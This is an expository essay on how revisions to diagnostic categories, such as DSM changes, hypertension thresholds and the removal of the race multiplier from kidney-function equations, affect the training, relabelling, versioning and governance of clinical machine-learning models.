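Outcomes that doctors influence are harder to use. Imagine 200 people who would each have a 20% risk of a stroke without treatment. Doctors diagnose hypertension in half of them and prescribe a drug that halves the risk. About 10 of the diagnosed people and 20 of the others then have a stroke. A model trained without data on who took the drug would predict a lower stroke risk for people like those diagnosed, and a committee that relied on it might conclude that the diagnosis was pointless.

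To predict what would have happened without treatment, a developer needs records of who was treated and has to assume that those records capture the reasons why. The untreated group in a randomised trial is a better source, but such trials are expensive, and for many conditions withholding treatment would be unethical.

Sometimes the outcome is a doctor's decision. *Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning* describes a model that predicts which patients will have a knee replaced. Worse knees need more surgery, but surgeons also consider the X-ray grade when they choose whom to operate on. A model trained on this target therefore partly learns to predict surgeons' decisions, and a developer who chose the target to avoid relying on the grade could reintroduce its influence.

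Developers also choose whether a model predicts the treatment patients received or the treatment experts recommend. *A radiographic artificial intelligence tool to identify candidates* describes a model trained on expert surgeons' judgments, made from X-rays, about which patients suited a partial knee replacement, and reports 79% accuracy. An earlier model, trained on the operations patients had, reached 89%. But it chose between fewer options, which is easier, so the scores don't show which target is better.

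Response to treatment is closer to what a patient wants to know. For example, in *Multifactorial Machine Learning Algorithm Integration of Pain Mechanisms*, Giordano, Arendt‐Nielsen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how well three weeks of common painkillers would work in people with painful knee osteoarthritis. Van Oosterzee, who warned that models could lock in the DSM's categories, also favours predicting prognosis over diagnosis. Predicting response to treatment can guide a prescription without anyone having to agree on where the disease begins and ends. But the response can't define the disease, because the same treatment can work for different conditions, as painkillers do for osteoarthritis and toothache.

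### Scores instead of categories

In psychiatry, the main alternative to categories is a set of dimensions. The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) arranges mental health problems from broad tendencies at the top to specific symptoms at the bottom, and describes a person by how strongly each applies. A person just below the threshold for depression would have almost the same profile as one just above it. A later committee could move the threshold without losing any information about either person.

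Ghosh, McVicar and colleagues (2022), in *What can we learn about the psychiatric diagnostic categories*, object that clinicians often have to make yes-or-no decisions, and that a dimensional profile is harder to explain to patients and officials than a named diagnosis. HiTOP's answer is to divide each dimension into ranges, as doctors do with blood pressure, but that brings back the problem of where to set the cutoffs.

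Their other objection, which is more serious for anyone hoping to move away from the DSM, is that much of the research behind HiTOP used questionnaires designed around DSM diagnoses. Dimensions derived from those questionnaires can't include symptoms the questionnaires left out. A developer who wants dimensions that could support a future revision should therefore also keep patients' descriptions in their own words.

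### Groups found without labels

An algorithm can also group similar cases without using any diagnoses, which is called unsupervised learning. Researchers then decide whether the groups mean anything. Lötsch, Ultsch and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, explain that there is no known answer to check the result against, so researchers judge it by formal measures or by its usefulness. In their demonstration with 1,797 scans of handwritten digits, the algorithm separated most of the digits but appeared to split the nines into two groups, perhaps because people write a nine in two ways. That split is a mistake if the goal is to sort mail, but someone studying handwriting might call it a discovery. Researchers grouping patients would have no equivalent of the ten known digits to check the groups against.

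Ghosh and colleagues applied this approach to 10,933 posts from LiveJournal, a blogging site, by people who said they had a psychiatric diagnosis. They extracted an average of 4.8 symptoms from each post, then used k-means, an algorithm that assigns every case to the nearest of a fixed number of group centres. Hearing voices appeared in all four of the resulting groups, while trouble with eating appeared in only one.

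The groups were barely distinct. Ghosh and colleagues measured their separation with the silhouette score. If *a* is a case's average distance from the others in its own group and *b* its average distance from those in the nearest other group, then for a case closer to its own group the score is

(*b* − *a*) / *b*.

The score approaches 1 when groups are far apart and is 0 when a case lies equally close to two of them. The average here was 0.046, which means a typical case was only about 5% further from the neighbouring group than from its own.

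Ghosh and colleagues conclude that categories of mental disorder will overlap whether people or computers create them, and that psychiatry needs to move beyond categories. Their result is compatible with that conclusion, but poor data would probably have produced it too. Five words from a blog post reveal little about a person's illness, and better-separated groups might appear in records of sleep, family history or the course of symptoms over years. The data were also not independent of the DSM. The posts came from communities for people with particular diagnoses, and the researchers had consulted the DSM and the ICD when they compiled their list of symptom words. They reply that people with the same diagnosis reported different symptoms. This shows that the diagnosis did not fully determine what people wrote, but it could still have influenced them.

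### What computational psychiatrists expect

In *Machine learning and its impact on psychiatric nosology*, Starke, Elger and De Clercq (2023) asked researchers in this field whether machine learning could redraw psychiatric classification, and whether it should. They invited 26 experts in Germany and Switzerland and interviewed 15 between April 2020 and July 2021. All 15 wanted a better classification. A few expected machine learning to provide it. Most were sceptical, although their own research used these methods.

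The sceptics disagreed about the obstacle. One thought classifying by symptoms was hopeless because different brain mechanisms can produce the same symptom, and wanted to start from the mechanisms. Another replied, in effect, that decades of research had not found any brain change that reliably indicated one disorder. A third thought the method was circular, because researchers feed existing diagnoses into the algorithm and its output must be matched to an outcome people already recognise to be useful. They still expected the method to suggest hypotheses and cast doubt on some labels.

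The circularity argument is strong when the labels are diagnoses but weaker for other targets. The knee study, for example, compared X-rays with the pain patients reported and exposed a gap in the doctors' grade. Reported symptoms provide less of an independent check in psychiatry, where the diagnostic criteria already consist largely of what patients say.

Opinions differed on whether machine learning should redraw the diagnostic categories. Optimists hoped for a system with fewer inherited assumptions and less reliance on patients' memories. One sceptic feared that psychiatry would discard the thinking behind old concepts such as schizophrenia along with the names. Several clinicians cared less about classification than about predicting how a patient would fare or which treatment would help. One said that if a biomarker indicated depression in someone who laughed, slept well and denied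 being depressed, that person was not depressed. This makes the patient's report decisive, which is reasonable for depression but not for mania, because someone in a manic episode can feel very well while ill.

Several participants also worried that patients would incorporate computerised diagnosis into their delusions, which already often featured computers and surveillance. Starke and colleagues link this to Hacking's looping effect and conclude that a classification based on machine learning would also need regular updating.

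Starke and colleagues acknowledge that fifteen people in two countries can't represent the profession. The interviews also took place before chatbots came into wide use. They are therefore more useful for the interviewees' arguments than as a forecast.

### Values, insurers and courts

Changing the target does not remove value judgements. A developer who predicts pain has decided that pain matters more than the appearance of the joint, and one who predicts survival has given no weight to pain. A convenient target can also cause unintended harm. Grote and Keeling cite a study of software that allocated extra care according to predicted health costs. The software put Black patients at a disadvantage because American health care spends less on them than on white patients with the same needs.

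Choosing a target is a judgement, and this is easier to see when the target has a plain name, such as pain or mobility. Patients can argue about which of the two a model should predict without first learning the history of a diagnosis. A reviewer can also train a version of the model on each target and count how many patients would be treated differently. If the number is large, the choice should not be left to the developer.

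Insurers and courts need a category rather than a profile of five scores, because an insurer has to pay or refuse and a court has to decide whether a claimant is disabled. The model can still produce only the scores, and a separate written rule can turn them into the category each decision requires. An insurer might set a higher cut-off for surgery than a doctor would for advice about exercise. The drawback is that someone may count as ill for one purpose and not for another, which already happens to people who meet the ICD's definition of gender incongruence but not the DSM's definition of gender dysphoria.

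Storing the measurement makes a diagnostic category easy to revise, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will revise it. Body mass index is a continuous number, so any hospital could quickly recalculate which patients have obesity under a new cut-off. The cut-off of 30 has still lasted for decades because guidelines, drug approvals and insurance rules refer to it.

Groups found by an algorithm can become entrenched in the same way. Researchers have begun to build on such groups. *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares racial disparities between them. To place a new patient in such a group, a hospital has to keep the group centres fixed. If the developer reruns the analysis on newer data, the centres move, and "group 3" no longer means the same thing in this year's records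 as in last year's. Once a trial has tested a drug in group 3, or an insurer has agreed to pay for the drug in that group, everyone involved has a reason not to rerun the analysis.

A group found by a clustering algorithm may be even harder to challenge than a diagnosis, because no committee has written down what the patients in it have in common. Developers who use such groups should therefore publish a plain description of each one, put a version number on every assignment and set a date for repeating the analysis. They should also allow the software to report that a patient fits none of the groups. K-means assigns every patient to a group, even those who fit none well, and these are the patients a future revision is most likely to affect.

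## Updating data and software after a revision

A well-chosen target makes a revision easier, but somebody still has to apply it to the stored data, the software and the patients whom the old boundary affected. This takes six steps.

1. Store the measurements behind every label, along with the version of the criteria that the clinician used.
2. Detect the change, whether a committee announces it or a laboratory makes it quietly.
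3. Sort the old records by whether the change could affect them, and relabel those that it could.
4. Retrain the model on the new labels.
5. Retest it before anyone relies on it.
6. Trace the patients who would have had a different diagnosis under the new rule.

The first step, recording the underlying measurements, has to happen years before the others. A program can recompute a label in seconds if the measurement it needs was stored, but nobody can now collect a blood sample that wasn't taken in 2019.

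### What to store with each label

| What to store | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement, with its date and method | Blood pressure 134/84, at a clinic, May 2021 | Recomputing the label |
| The version of the diagnostic criteria | The 2017 American guideline | Knowing which rule the label follows |
| The version of the code list | ICD-10-CM, 2021 | Translating codes that later change |
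| Any formula applied to the measurement | The 2009 kidney equation | Replacing the formula |
| Who made the diagnosis | A family doctor | Checking whether labels depend on the assessor |
| Whether software suggested it | No | Keeping a set of independent diagnoses |

The criteria and the code list need separate entries because they change at different times. When American cardiologists lowered the threshold for hypertension in 2017, the diagnosis code, I10, stayed the same, so a database that tracked only code versions would have shown no change.

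Clinicians seldom note which criteria they applied, so a hospital will often have to infer the version from the date of the diagnosis. It should mark those entries as inferred, since some doctors adopt new criteria years after others. It should also keep the old labels when it adds new ones. A committee may change the criteria again, as thyroid specialists did in 2018, and anyone who later reviews a patient's treatment needs to know what the doctor believed at the time.

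### Relabelling 200,000 records

Suppose a hospital has 200,000 labelled records when a committee moves a diagnostic boundary. In 188,000 of them, the patient is far enough from both the old and new boundaries that the label stays the same. Of the 12,000 near the boundary, 8,400 contain the measurements that the new definition needs, so a short program can recompute their labels. A person has to read the charts for the remaining 3,600. At ten minutes each, that takes 600 hours, or 15 weeks for one full-time reviewer. Reading all 200,000 charts would take more than 33,000 hours.

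The 600 hours cover one reading of each chart by one person. Having a second reviewer independently read a tenth of the charts would take another 60 hours and show how much the new labels depend on the reader. That check is worth the extra time for a diagnosis like NIFTP, where specialists often disagree about borderline cases.

Sorting is less reliable when the measurement is missing, because the hospital has to use indirect signs, such as a diagnosis with no prescription, to guess who is near the boundary. Some affected patients will end up among the 188,000. The hospital could roughly estimate how many by reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen charts from that group.

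Dropping the 3,600 difficult records would remove only 1.8% of the data but 30% of the records near the boundary, and these records probably differ from the others. Measurements are more likely to be missing for patients who rarely see a doctor, so a model trained without these records would learn the new boundary mainly from well-documented patients. Keeping these records with their old labels could be worse. If most of them came from one clinic, and the inputs reveal the clinic, the model could learn to apply the old rule there and the new rule everywhere else.

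### When nobody stored the measurements

The original material sometimes survives even if the measurement doesn't. A pathologist can re-examine a slide, and software can remeasure an old ECG or scan. Another laboratory or the patient's family doctor may also have the result.

Failing that, the reading may be in the notes. A language model can search thousands of charts for it, with clinicians checking a sample. The developer should ask the model for the reading and the sentence that contains it, not for a diagnosis, because a diagnosis would depend on whichever boundary the model has learned.

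If the hospital can pay for only 150 hours of reading, it should choose 900 of the 3,600 charts at random instead of starting with the easiest. Suppose the new definition changes the label in 270 of them, or 30%. The 95% interval is about 27% to 33%, so roughly 970 to 1,190 of the 3,600 labels are out of date. The hospital doesn't know which of the unread charts are affected. But if all 3,600 patients were negative under the old rule, the developer can label each unread record 0.3 instead of yes or no, since most training methods accept fractions. This keeps the average label correct for patients near the boundary, but it doesn't help the model learn which of them meet the new definition.

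Sometimes a patient's record has no trace of a measurement the new definition needs, typically because nobody used to take it. The old label should then keep its old version number and stay out of the new training set. The hospital can start taking the measurement at patients' next visits. Until it has enough measurements, it should tell clinicians that the model still follows the earlier definition.

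### Retraining, retesting and tracing patients

A model that predicts a measurement may need only a new cut-off. Otherwise, the developer sets aside some of the relabelled boundary records for testing, then retrains the model on the new labels. No patient should have records in both the training and test sets, because the model may then score well by recognising patients from its training data.

After the model is retrained, the discordant-case test shows whether it follows the new rule, and a comparison with the old model on patients far from the boundary shows whether retraining has made it worse for them. Often a regulator must also approve the change before clinicians can use the new version.

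To trace patients, a hospital must keep a log from the first day of use of what the model reported about each one. If recomputing changes 2,800 of the 8,400 labels and chart review changes another 1,080, the hospital has 3,880 records to follow up, though some may belong to the same person. Some patients may need treatment they never received, and others may be taking a drug for a condition whose criteria they no longer meet. A clinician has to decide whom to contact first, and whether hearing about the change would help a patient whose treatment would stay the same.

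### Four designs for the software

In *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems*, Florian Stummer, a researcher in general practice at the University of Halle-Wittenberg, proposes seven designs for software that handles clinical data, four of which concern revisions. The reasons for these four are plausible, but nobody has tested any of them in a production system.

The first is a version gate for terminology. Each record includes the edition of the code list used to code it. When an analysis mixes editions, the software translates the codes with official conversion tables and sets aside any that have no equivalent, instead of dropping them or forcing a match. The gate accepts a new edition only after clinicians have reviewed the changed codes and developers have revalidated the model. In an invented example, 3,200 of 50,000 German records come from a practice that still used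 the previous year's edition, and the gate diverts them. This gate would miss the 2017 revision of hypertension, which changed the diagnostic criteria but not the code, so it would also have to check the version of the criteria.

A second design keeps parallel clinical and billing records. A German doctor may enter the code for hypertension for a patient whose blood pressure is only borderline, because it is the closest code and justifies a follow-up visit. The billing record would list hypertension and the clinical record would list "borderline", so the hospital could measure how often the two differ. Filling in the clinical record is expensive, so Stummer suggests that software could infer part of it from notes, prescriptions and test results. This is risky for a contested category, because the software would apply its own learned boundary for that category. Inferred entries should at least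 be distinguishable from those a clinician wrote.

The third design is monitoring that separates a change in disease from a change in coding. For each code, the software tracks which other codes accompany it, which patients receive it, which hospitals use it and at what time of year. A change in disease should affect related conditions together. A change in coding practice should affect codes in the same billing group, and a new edition of the code list should shift code use around its release date. In the example, a code for diabetes with high blood sugar becomes more common after regional billing guidance encourages doctors to code more specifically.

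This scheme has no separate category for a change in diagnostic criteria. After a committee lowers the threshold for hypertension, diagnoses of hypertension and related conditions might rise together without a new edition of the codes, and the rise would look like a real increase in disease. Stored measurements would help distinguish the two. If blood-pressure readings are the same as last year but diagnoses have risen by a third, higher blood pressure does not explain the increase.

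The last of the four is meant to interrupt the feedback loop described earlier, in which a model's answers become training data. When a clinician accepts an AI suggestion, the software tags the entry with the model's version, its confidence and whether the clinician changed anything. Developers track the share of tagged entries in each new training set. If that share exceeds 15%, automatic retraining pauses until someone has examined the loop. Stummer offers 15% only as a starting point that needs calibration. In the example, the share has risen from 4% to 12% in three quarters, which is still below the threshold, so retraining goes ahead with a warning.

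Developers should calculate the share of tagged records separately for those near the boundary, because it can be high there even when the overall share is low. If 20,000 of 200,000 records carry the tag, the overall share is 10% and retraining proceeds. But if 6,000 of those 20,000 are among the 12,000 records near the boundary, the share there is 50%. The tag must also distinguish diagnoses that software suggested from notes it only drafted. Most American hospitals on Epic's record system have adopted AI scribes, and if every drafted note counted, many would exceed 15% almost immediately.

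During the pause, the old model stays in use, and after a revision its diagnostic boundary is outdated. The pause should therefore stop automatic retraining but still allow a developer to retrain deliberately on relabelled records.

Stummer advises small teams to start with the monitoring, the pause, and a check on how trustworthy incoming codes are, and to add the version gate and the parallel records later. For a contested category, version tags should come first, because a team can add monitoring at any time but can't reliably reconstruct versions that nobody recorded.

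### A multiplier for Black patients' kidneys

American kidney medicine recently made a correction of this kind nationwide. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood plasma the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. A rate below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease. A patient with a rate of 20 or less can start accumulating time on the transplant waiting list without being on dialysis, and waiting time counts towards priority for a kidney.

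Measuring the rate directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. Researchers derived the equations for this estimate from people whose filtration rate they had measured. At the same age, sex and creatinine level, the Black participants had a higher measured rate on average. The 1999 equation therefore multiplied Black patients' estimates by about 1.21, and its 2009 successor by 1.159.

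For a Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18, the 2009 equation gave

18 × 1.159 = 20.9,

or about 21, which is over the limit of 20. A patient of any other race with the same age, sex and creatinine could join the list. The multiplier made this difference for Black patients whose unadjusted estimate was between about 17.3 and 20. Someone losing 2 points a year would have qualified about 16 months later than without it. The multiplier also affected earlier stages of the disease. Consumer Reports cites a study of more than 56,000 patients in the Boston area, in which removing it would have moved a third of the Black patients to a more severe stage.

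### The arguments over removing it

The 1999 researchers attributed the difference to Black people having more muscle on average. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, call this an unsupported misconception. They and other critics argue that race is a social category and a poor proxy for ancestry or muscle, and that the multiplier delayed care for a group with unusually high rates of kidney failure.

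*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) makes the fullest case against removal. Williams points out that the multiplier came from measured filtration, not from a theory about muscle, so doubts about the theory don't refute the number. A social category can also improve a prediction. The evidence for the muscle explanation is mixed. In one American study, adjusting for muscle did not remove the racial difference in creatinine, but Williams objects that the researchers estimated muscle by an imprecise electrical method. In a small French study that measured muscle on CT scans, muscle accounted for almost all of the difference. Critics also note that the multiplier makes estimates worse in several African countries. Williams replies that people there have less muscle on average than Black Americans. That may be true, but it also shows how little the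 word "Black" reveals about a patient's muscle.

Some of the opposition came from people who had worked on the equations. In a 2020 commentary quoted by MDedge, Levey and co-authors asked for "a more cautious approach", including a second blood test, for a protein called cystatin C, and openness with patients about the use of race.

In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race, which Inker and colleagues had produced by refitting the old data. The errors given below come from HealthDay's *Studies Evaluate Accuracy of eGFR Equations That Omit Race* (2021) for the old equation and from Williams for the new one.

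| Typical error against measured GFR | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 equation, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new equation's error for Black participants is about the same size as before but in the other direction, and its error for everyone else is larger. The gap between the two groups' errors has grown from 3.2 points to 7.5. ADLM, an association of laboratory specialists, describes the new equation as less accurate in both groups but accurate enough for clinical use.

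Much of the dispute is about two kinds of equal treatment. Under the 2021 equation, two people of the same age and sex with the same creatinine get the same estimate. The 2009 equation came closer to giving the same estimate, on average, to people with the same true kidney function. If average creatinine at a given level of function differs between groups, no equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex can do both. Better data could show how large that difference is, but people still have to decide which kind of equality matters more and whose errors are worse. Overestimating kidney function can delay a transplant, and underestimating it can lead to a diagnosis the person doesn't need.

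Williams cites projections that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose the diagnosis of chronic kidney disease and another 4.59 million would move to a milder stage. Among Black adults, 434,000 would gain the diagnosis and 584,000 would move to a more severe stage. Williams would prefer separate equations for Black and non-Black patients. These would probably give the smallest average errors, but the result would depend even more on the patient's race.

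Better measurement can resolve part of the dispute. A race-free equation that uses both creatinine and cystatin C is more accurate than one that uses either alone, and its errors differ less between Black and other patients. Few laboratories offered it at first. *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* cites a 2023 College of American Pathologists survey in which 7.3% of laboratories had adopted the combined equation, compared with 65.8% for the new creatinine equation.

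That second figure had risen quickly. In March 2022 only 30.3% of surveyed laboratories had switched, although 76.9% knew of the recommendation, according to the AMA's *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care*. The health system for US veterans had told all its laboratories to switch by 1 April that year. The two largest commercial chains had also switched, and because these surveys count laboratories rather than tests, they may understate how many patients got the new estimate. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of other specialties and institutions that have moved away from tools that use race.

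Because the switch was staggered, two kidney estimates from 2022 in a model's training data may come from different equations, even if the patients' blood was identical. Researchers who have the creatinine values can avoid this problem by recalculating the estimates. *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence* (Oliver, Nee and colleagues, 2024) calculated every estimate under both equations, using measurements from 2016 to 2019 for 1.5 million adults in the US military's health system.

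### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the American waiting list, barred race-based estimates of kidney function from 27 July 2022. That helped future patients but not those who had already joined the list late. The network therefore allows Black candidates who registered before the ban to receive the waiting time they would have had under a race-neutral equation. It required every kidney transplant programme to inform everyone on its list, search for old test results, apply for corrections and confirm that it had finished, all within one year of 5 January 2023.

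In the first six months, 506 candidates with corrected waiting times received a kidney, according to UNOS, the organisation that ran the list for the network. In the latest national figures, from a study by Khazanchi and colleagues that HealthDay summarises, 21,119 candidates received corrections from January 2023 through June 2025. They gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time, and 51,061 years in total. The study covered 56,344 Black candidates, according to HCPLive (2026), so about 37% of them received corrections. A gain of 1.7 years is substantial, since the average wait for a kidney is three to five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

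The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, and the researchers found no significant loss for other candidates. Kidneys are scarce, though, so moving one patient up the list puts them ahead of someone else, and a small loss spread over 125,000 other people would be hard to detect. The researchers also compared periods before and after the change without randomising, so other developments may have contributed to the increase. Boston Medical Center, where some of them work, adds that transplant centres differed in how consistently they used the corrections.

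Records at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago show where such a search fails. Staff there went through the charts of 274 Black candidates by hand, looking for the oldest result that was at or below 20 without the multiplier and above 20 with it.

| Outcome of the search | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Gained waiting time | 109 |
| No qualifying test result in the hospital's records | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
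| No longer on the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 109 gained an average of 2.7 years (median 1.7), and one gained 21 years. By July 2024, 27 of them had received a kidney. Nobody knows how many of the 104 would have qualified with complete records. Obayemi and colleagues suspect that many had blood tests in emergency departments, family practices or commercial laboratories whose results the hospital could not see. Others may have had no early tests because they learned of their disease only when they needed emergency dialysis. A correction that depends on old measurements leaves out the people who had the least care. Obayemi and colleagues propose having staff help patients request old results from other providers.

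The network has kept the correction open. OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) announced an updated policy, which took effect on 10 September 2025 and requires programmes to tell candidates the outcome of an application within 10 business days of receiving it. The network also monitors what happens to Black candidates after the change. OPTN (2024) lists measures that include their kidney function at listing, how many join the waiting list before dialysis, how long they wait and how many die waiting. A hospital that revises a diagnostic model could draw up a similar list before it begins, because a count of corrected records can't show whether patients are better off.

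### A visible rule and a learned boundary

The kidney correction was feasible because the multiplier was one published number. Critics could calculate whom it affected and object to it, and a laboratory could replace the equation without retraining a model.

In a neural network trained on diagnoses made under the 2009 equation, the effect of the race multiplier would be spread across the weights, the values that training adjusts. Removing race from the inputs might not remove it, because other inputs can reveal race. The developer would have to recompute the labels from creatinine, retrain the network and test it on the Black patients whose diagnosis depends on which equation is used.

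Psychiatrists had to choose between written rules and rules fitted to data more than half a century ago. In 1968, Robert Spitzer, who would later argue for removing homosexuality from the DSM, introduced a diagnostic program called DIAGNO. Clinicians rated a patient's symptoms, and the program used a series of true-or-false questions to reach a diagnosis. Spitzer (1968) presented it as a way to eliminate one kind of unreliability, since the same ratings always produced the same diagnosis.

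Spitzer and Endicott (1975), in *Computer Applications in Psychiatry*, print some of DIAGNO's rules in plain English. One question separated two kinds of severe depression. DIAGNO diagnosed women over 45 and men over 55 with an "involutional reaction", an illness psychiatrists then associated with later life, if they had no previous hospital stays. It diagnosed everyone else who reached that question with a "psychotic depressive reaction". The DSM dropped the involutional diagnosis in 1980. A programmer could have made the same change to DIAGNO by deleting the question and sending every patient to the second answer. Even a reader with no training in computing could have asked why the age limit was ten years lower for women.

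Other researchers at the time fitted statistical formulas to patients whom clinicians had already diagnosed, much as developers train classifiers now. Spitzer and Endicott thought computer diagnosis of either kind had the advantage of "explicit and public" rules. They preferred their own method because it needed no data from diagnosed patients and did not depend on the peculiarities of one sample. In a comparison they report, the written rules agreed with clinicians as well as the fitted formulas did on patients like those used to develop the formulas, and agreed better than the formulas on a new population.

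For 100 patients, the second version of the program, *DIAGNO II*, agreed with clinicians as well as clinicians agreed with one another. The third version could give 79 diagnoses from the DSM, and it matched the therapist's diagnosis in 65 of 100 cases in *Can the Computer Assist Clinicians in Psychiatric Diagnosis?* (1974). The programs depended on clinicians to turn a conversation into ratings, and a list of true-or-false questions cannot extract measurements from an X-ray. A developer today can use a learned model to extract the measurements and a written rule to turn them into a diagnosis, so that most revisions change only the rule.

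Written rules still go out of date if nobody maintains them. The kidney multiplier was in print for 22 years before the task force recommended an equation without it. Psychiatric researchers have a similar problem with OPCRIT, a checklist of 90 symptoms and other items. *The health informatics cohort enhancement project (HICE)* describes how its software can produce diagnoses under several classifications from one set of answers. This is close to the ideal of storing observations and applying the definition afterwards. But Richard, Pignon and colleagues (2018), in *ODIP (OUTIL DE DIAGNOSTIC INFORMATISé DES PSYCHOSES / PSYCHOSIS COMPUTERIZED DIAGNOSTIC TOOL)*, complain that many of the diagnoses it produces are no longer in use and that the software has not kept up with newer classifications. They built a simpler tool with 13 items, but based it on the DSM-IV, which the DSM-5 had replaced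 five years earlier. The shorter list takes much less time to complete, but a hospital that stored only those 13 items would have less data for recomputing diagnoses at the next revision.

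## Deciding who may revise the category and approve the revised model

Keeping a diagnostic model up to date takes two decisions by different bodies. A medical authority decides whether to change the category, and a regulator decides whether a maker may sell a model that uses the changed category. If the law requires no approval, the hospital alone decides whether to use the model. Either decision can be made without the other, so doctors can adopt a new definition while the only approved model still follows the old one, and a maker can adopt a proposed definition that no authority has accepted.

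### How the DSM and the ICD change now

The American Psychiatric Association used to change the DSM only through full revisions, often more than a decade apart. It now also amends the current version as proposals come in. Anyone can submit one, according to the Association's *Submit Proposals for Making Changes to DSM-5-TR*. Most proposals need data showing that the change would make the diagnosis more valid (closer to a real and distinct condition) and clinicians could apply it consistently. The proposer must also consider possible harms. Specialists review the evidence, a steering committee posts well-supported proposals for public comment, and the Association's Assembly and trustees make the final decision. In spring 2026, for example, the Association invited comments on clearer severity ratings for autism, according to its page on the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders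 (DSM-5-TR)*.

The World Health Organization also accepts proposals from anyone through its ICD-11 website. It publishes updates every year, but changes that would disrupt international statistics follow a longer cycle. The United States still uses its own version of the ICD-10. Two federal agencies discuss changes to it at public meetings twice a year, and most changes take effect on 1 October.

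American psychiatry combines the two systems. Oquendo and colleagues (2026) note in *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM* that the codes on a bill come from the ICD-10-CM, while billing and reimbursement also rely on the DSM's criteria. A private association can therefore change who qualifies for a government code while the code itself stays the same. A hospital that watches only the annual code update would miss such a change.

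### The plan for the next DSM

On 28 January 2026 the Association published five papers on the manual's future, which it summarised in *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026). The committee behind them wants a mainly digital manual that changes continuously, probably with yearly updates. It also wants to rename the manual the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*, because the word "statistical" dates from a time when the manual was used to collect hospital and census figures.

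An assessment would have four parts: the patient's circumstances, biological findings, diagnoses, and symptoms that occur across many disorders. In *The Future DSM* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), the psychiatrist Awais Aftab retells an example from the papers about a patient with prolonged grief disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and alcohol use disorder. The clinician would record a low income, a threatened job, childhood abuse and irritable bowel syndrome as circumstances, and an overactive amygdala (a brain region involved in fear) as a biological finding. The clinician would also rate the severity of each diagnosis and list anxiety as a symptom that occurs across disorders.

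Clinicians could also choose how specific to make a diagnosis. An emergency doctor who sees someone in a psychotic episode often can't tell whether the cause is schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Oquendo, the committee's chair, told reporters that clinicians feel compelled to name a specific disorder anyway, according to Scientific American's *Psychiatrists plan to overhaul the mental health bible*. Under the plan, the doctor could record "psychosis" and leave the specific disorder undecided.

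That would give a developer more honest labels, but the codes might hide the improvement. The committee expects clinicians to record these broad diagnoses with existing codes such as "unspecified depressive disorder". The same code would then mean a case that fitted nothing better in records from before the change, and a deliberately broad diagnosis in later ones. Aftab objects to the word "unspecified" because earlier editions of the manual gave such diagnoses almost second-class status.

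The biological part would be nearly empty at first. The committee accepts that Alzheimer's disease is the only condition in the manual with an established biomarker, a measurable biological sign of disease. It wants rules for adding others once the evidence is good enough. One candidate is a genetic risk score for schizophrenia. People with scores in the top tenth have 2.3 times the odds of the diagnosis, but if about 1 person in 100 has schizophrenia, roughly 98 in 100 of those high scorers don't have it. Another candidate is C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation that is raised in about 27% of people with depression and may help predict which drug will work.

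In the Association's podcast *Mental Health Pathfinders*, the committee's leaders say they want continuous updates because nobody should have to wait 10 or 12 years for a new edition before learning what researchers have found. They would still keep categories because a doctor has to make a yes-or-no decision about whether to treat. Oquendo and colleagues also worry that clinicians and patients come to see the listed disorders as fixed and definitive, and they hope that recording symptoms across diagnostic boundaries will discourage this.

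None of this had replaced the DSM-5-TR by the end of 2026. In May, *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (Psychiatric News, 2026) described the new name as settled, and the committee had a subcommittee for the "living document". In August, a former committee member wrote in *I'm Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* (Nautilus, 2026) that the next edition would appear "in the coming years". The Association was still planning it in October, according to Sears's *Is It Time to Rethink Psychiatry's Diagnostic Bible?* (2026). A developer should therefore train on the DSM-5-TR and its amendments, not on the proposed structure.

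### Objections to the plan

The critics want incompatible things. In *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Ghaemi and Ruffalo complain that the plan adds biomarkers and social context before anyone has checked whether the diagnoses are real. They point out that a research group in the 1970s identified 14 valid diagnoses, which the DSM expanded to 292 in 1980, and conclude that the other 278 were invalid. That goes too far, because a diagnosis nobody has validated may still turn out to be sound. But the manual gives readers little help in telling validated diagnoses from unvalidated ones. Aftab wants it to summarise the evidence for each diagnosis, including how well clinicians agree on it. A developer could use such a summary to decide which labels to trust.

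Ghaemi and Ruffalo may prefer to abolish the DSM and let doctors rely on textbooks and research, with ICD codes for billing. This would also remove the shared criteria. Two hospitals could then use the same code with criteria from different textbooks, and a model trained on data from both would learn a mixture of the two.

In *The DSM needs more than revision*, Veldmeijer, Batstra and Van Os (2026) doubt that more biology will help individual patients, because average differences between groups are a poor guide to any one person. They would keep only coarse categories, such as depression or psychosis, for planning and access to care, and replace finer subtypes with a conversation about the patient's life. Coarse categories would probably need fewer revisions, but they would also make poorer training labels for choosing a treatment, because they group very different patients together.

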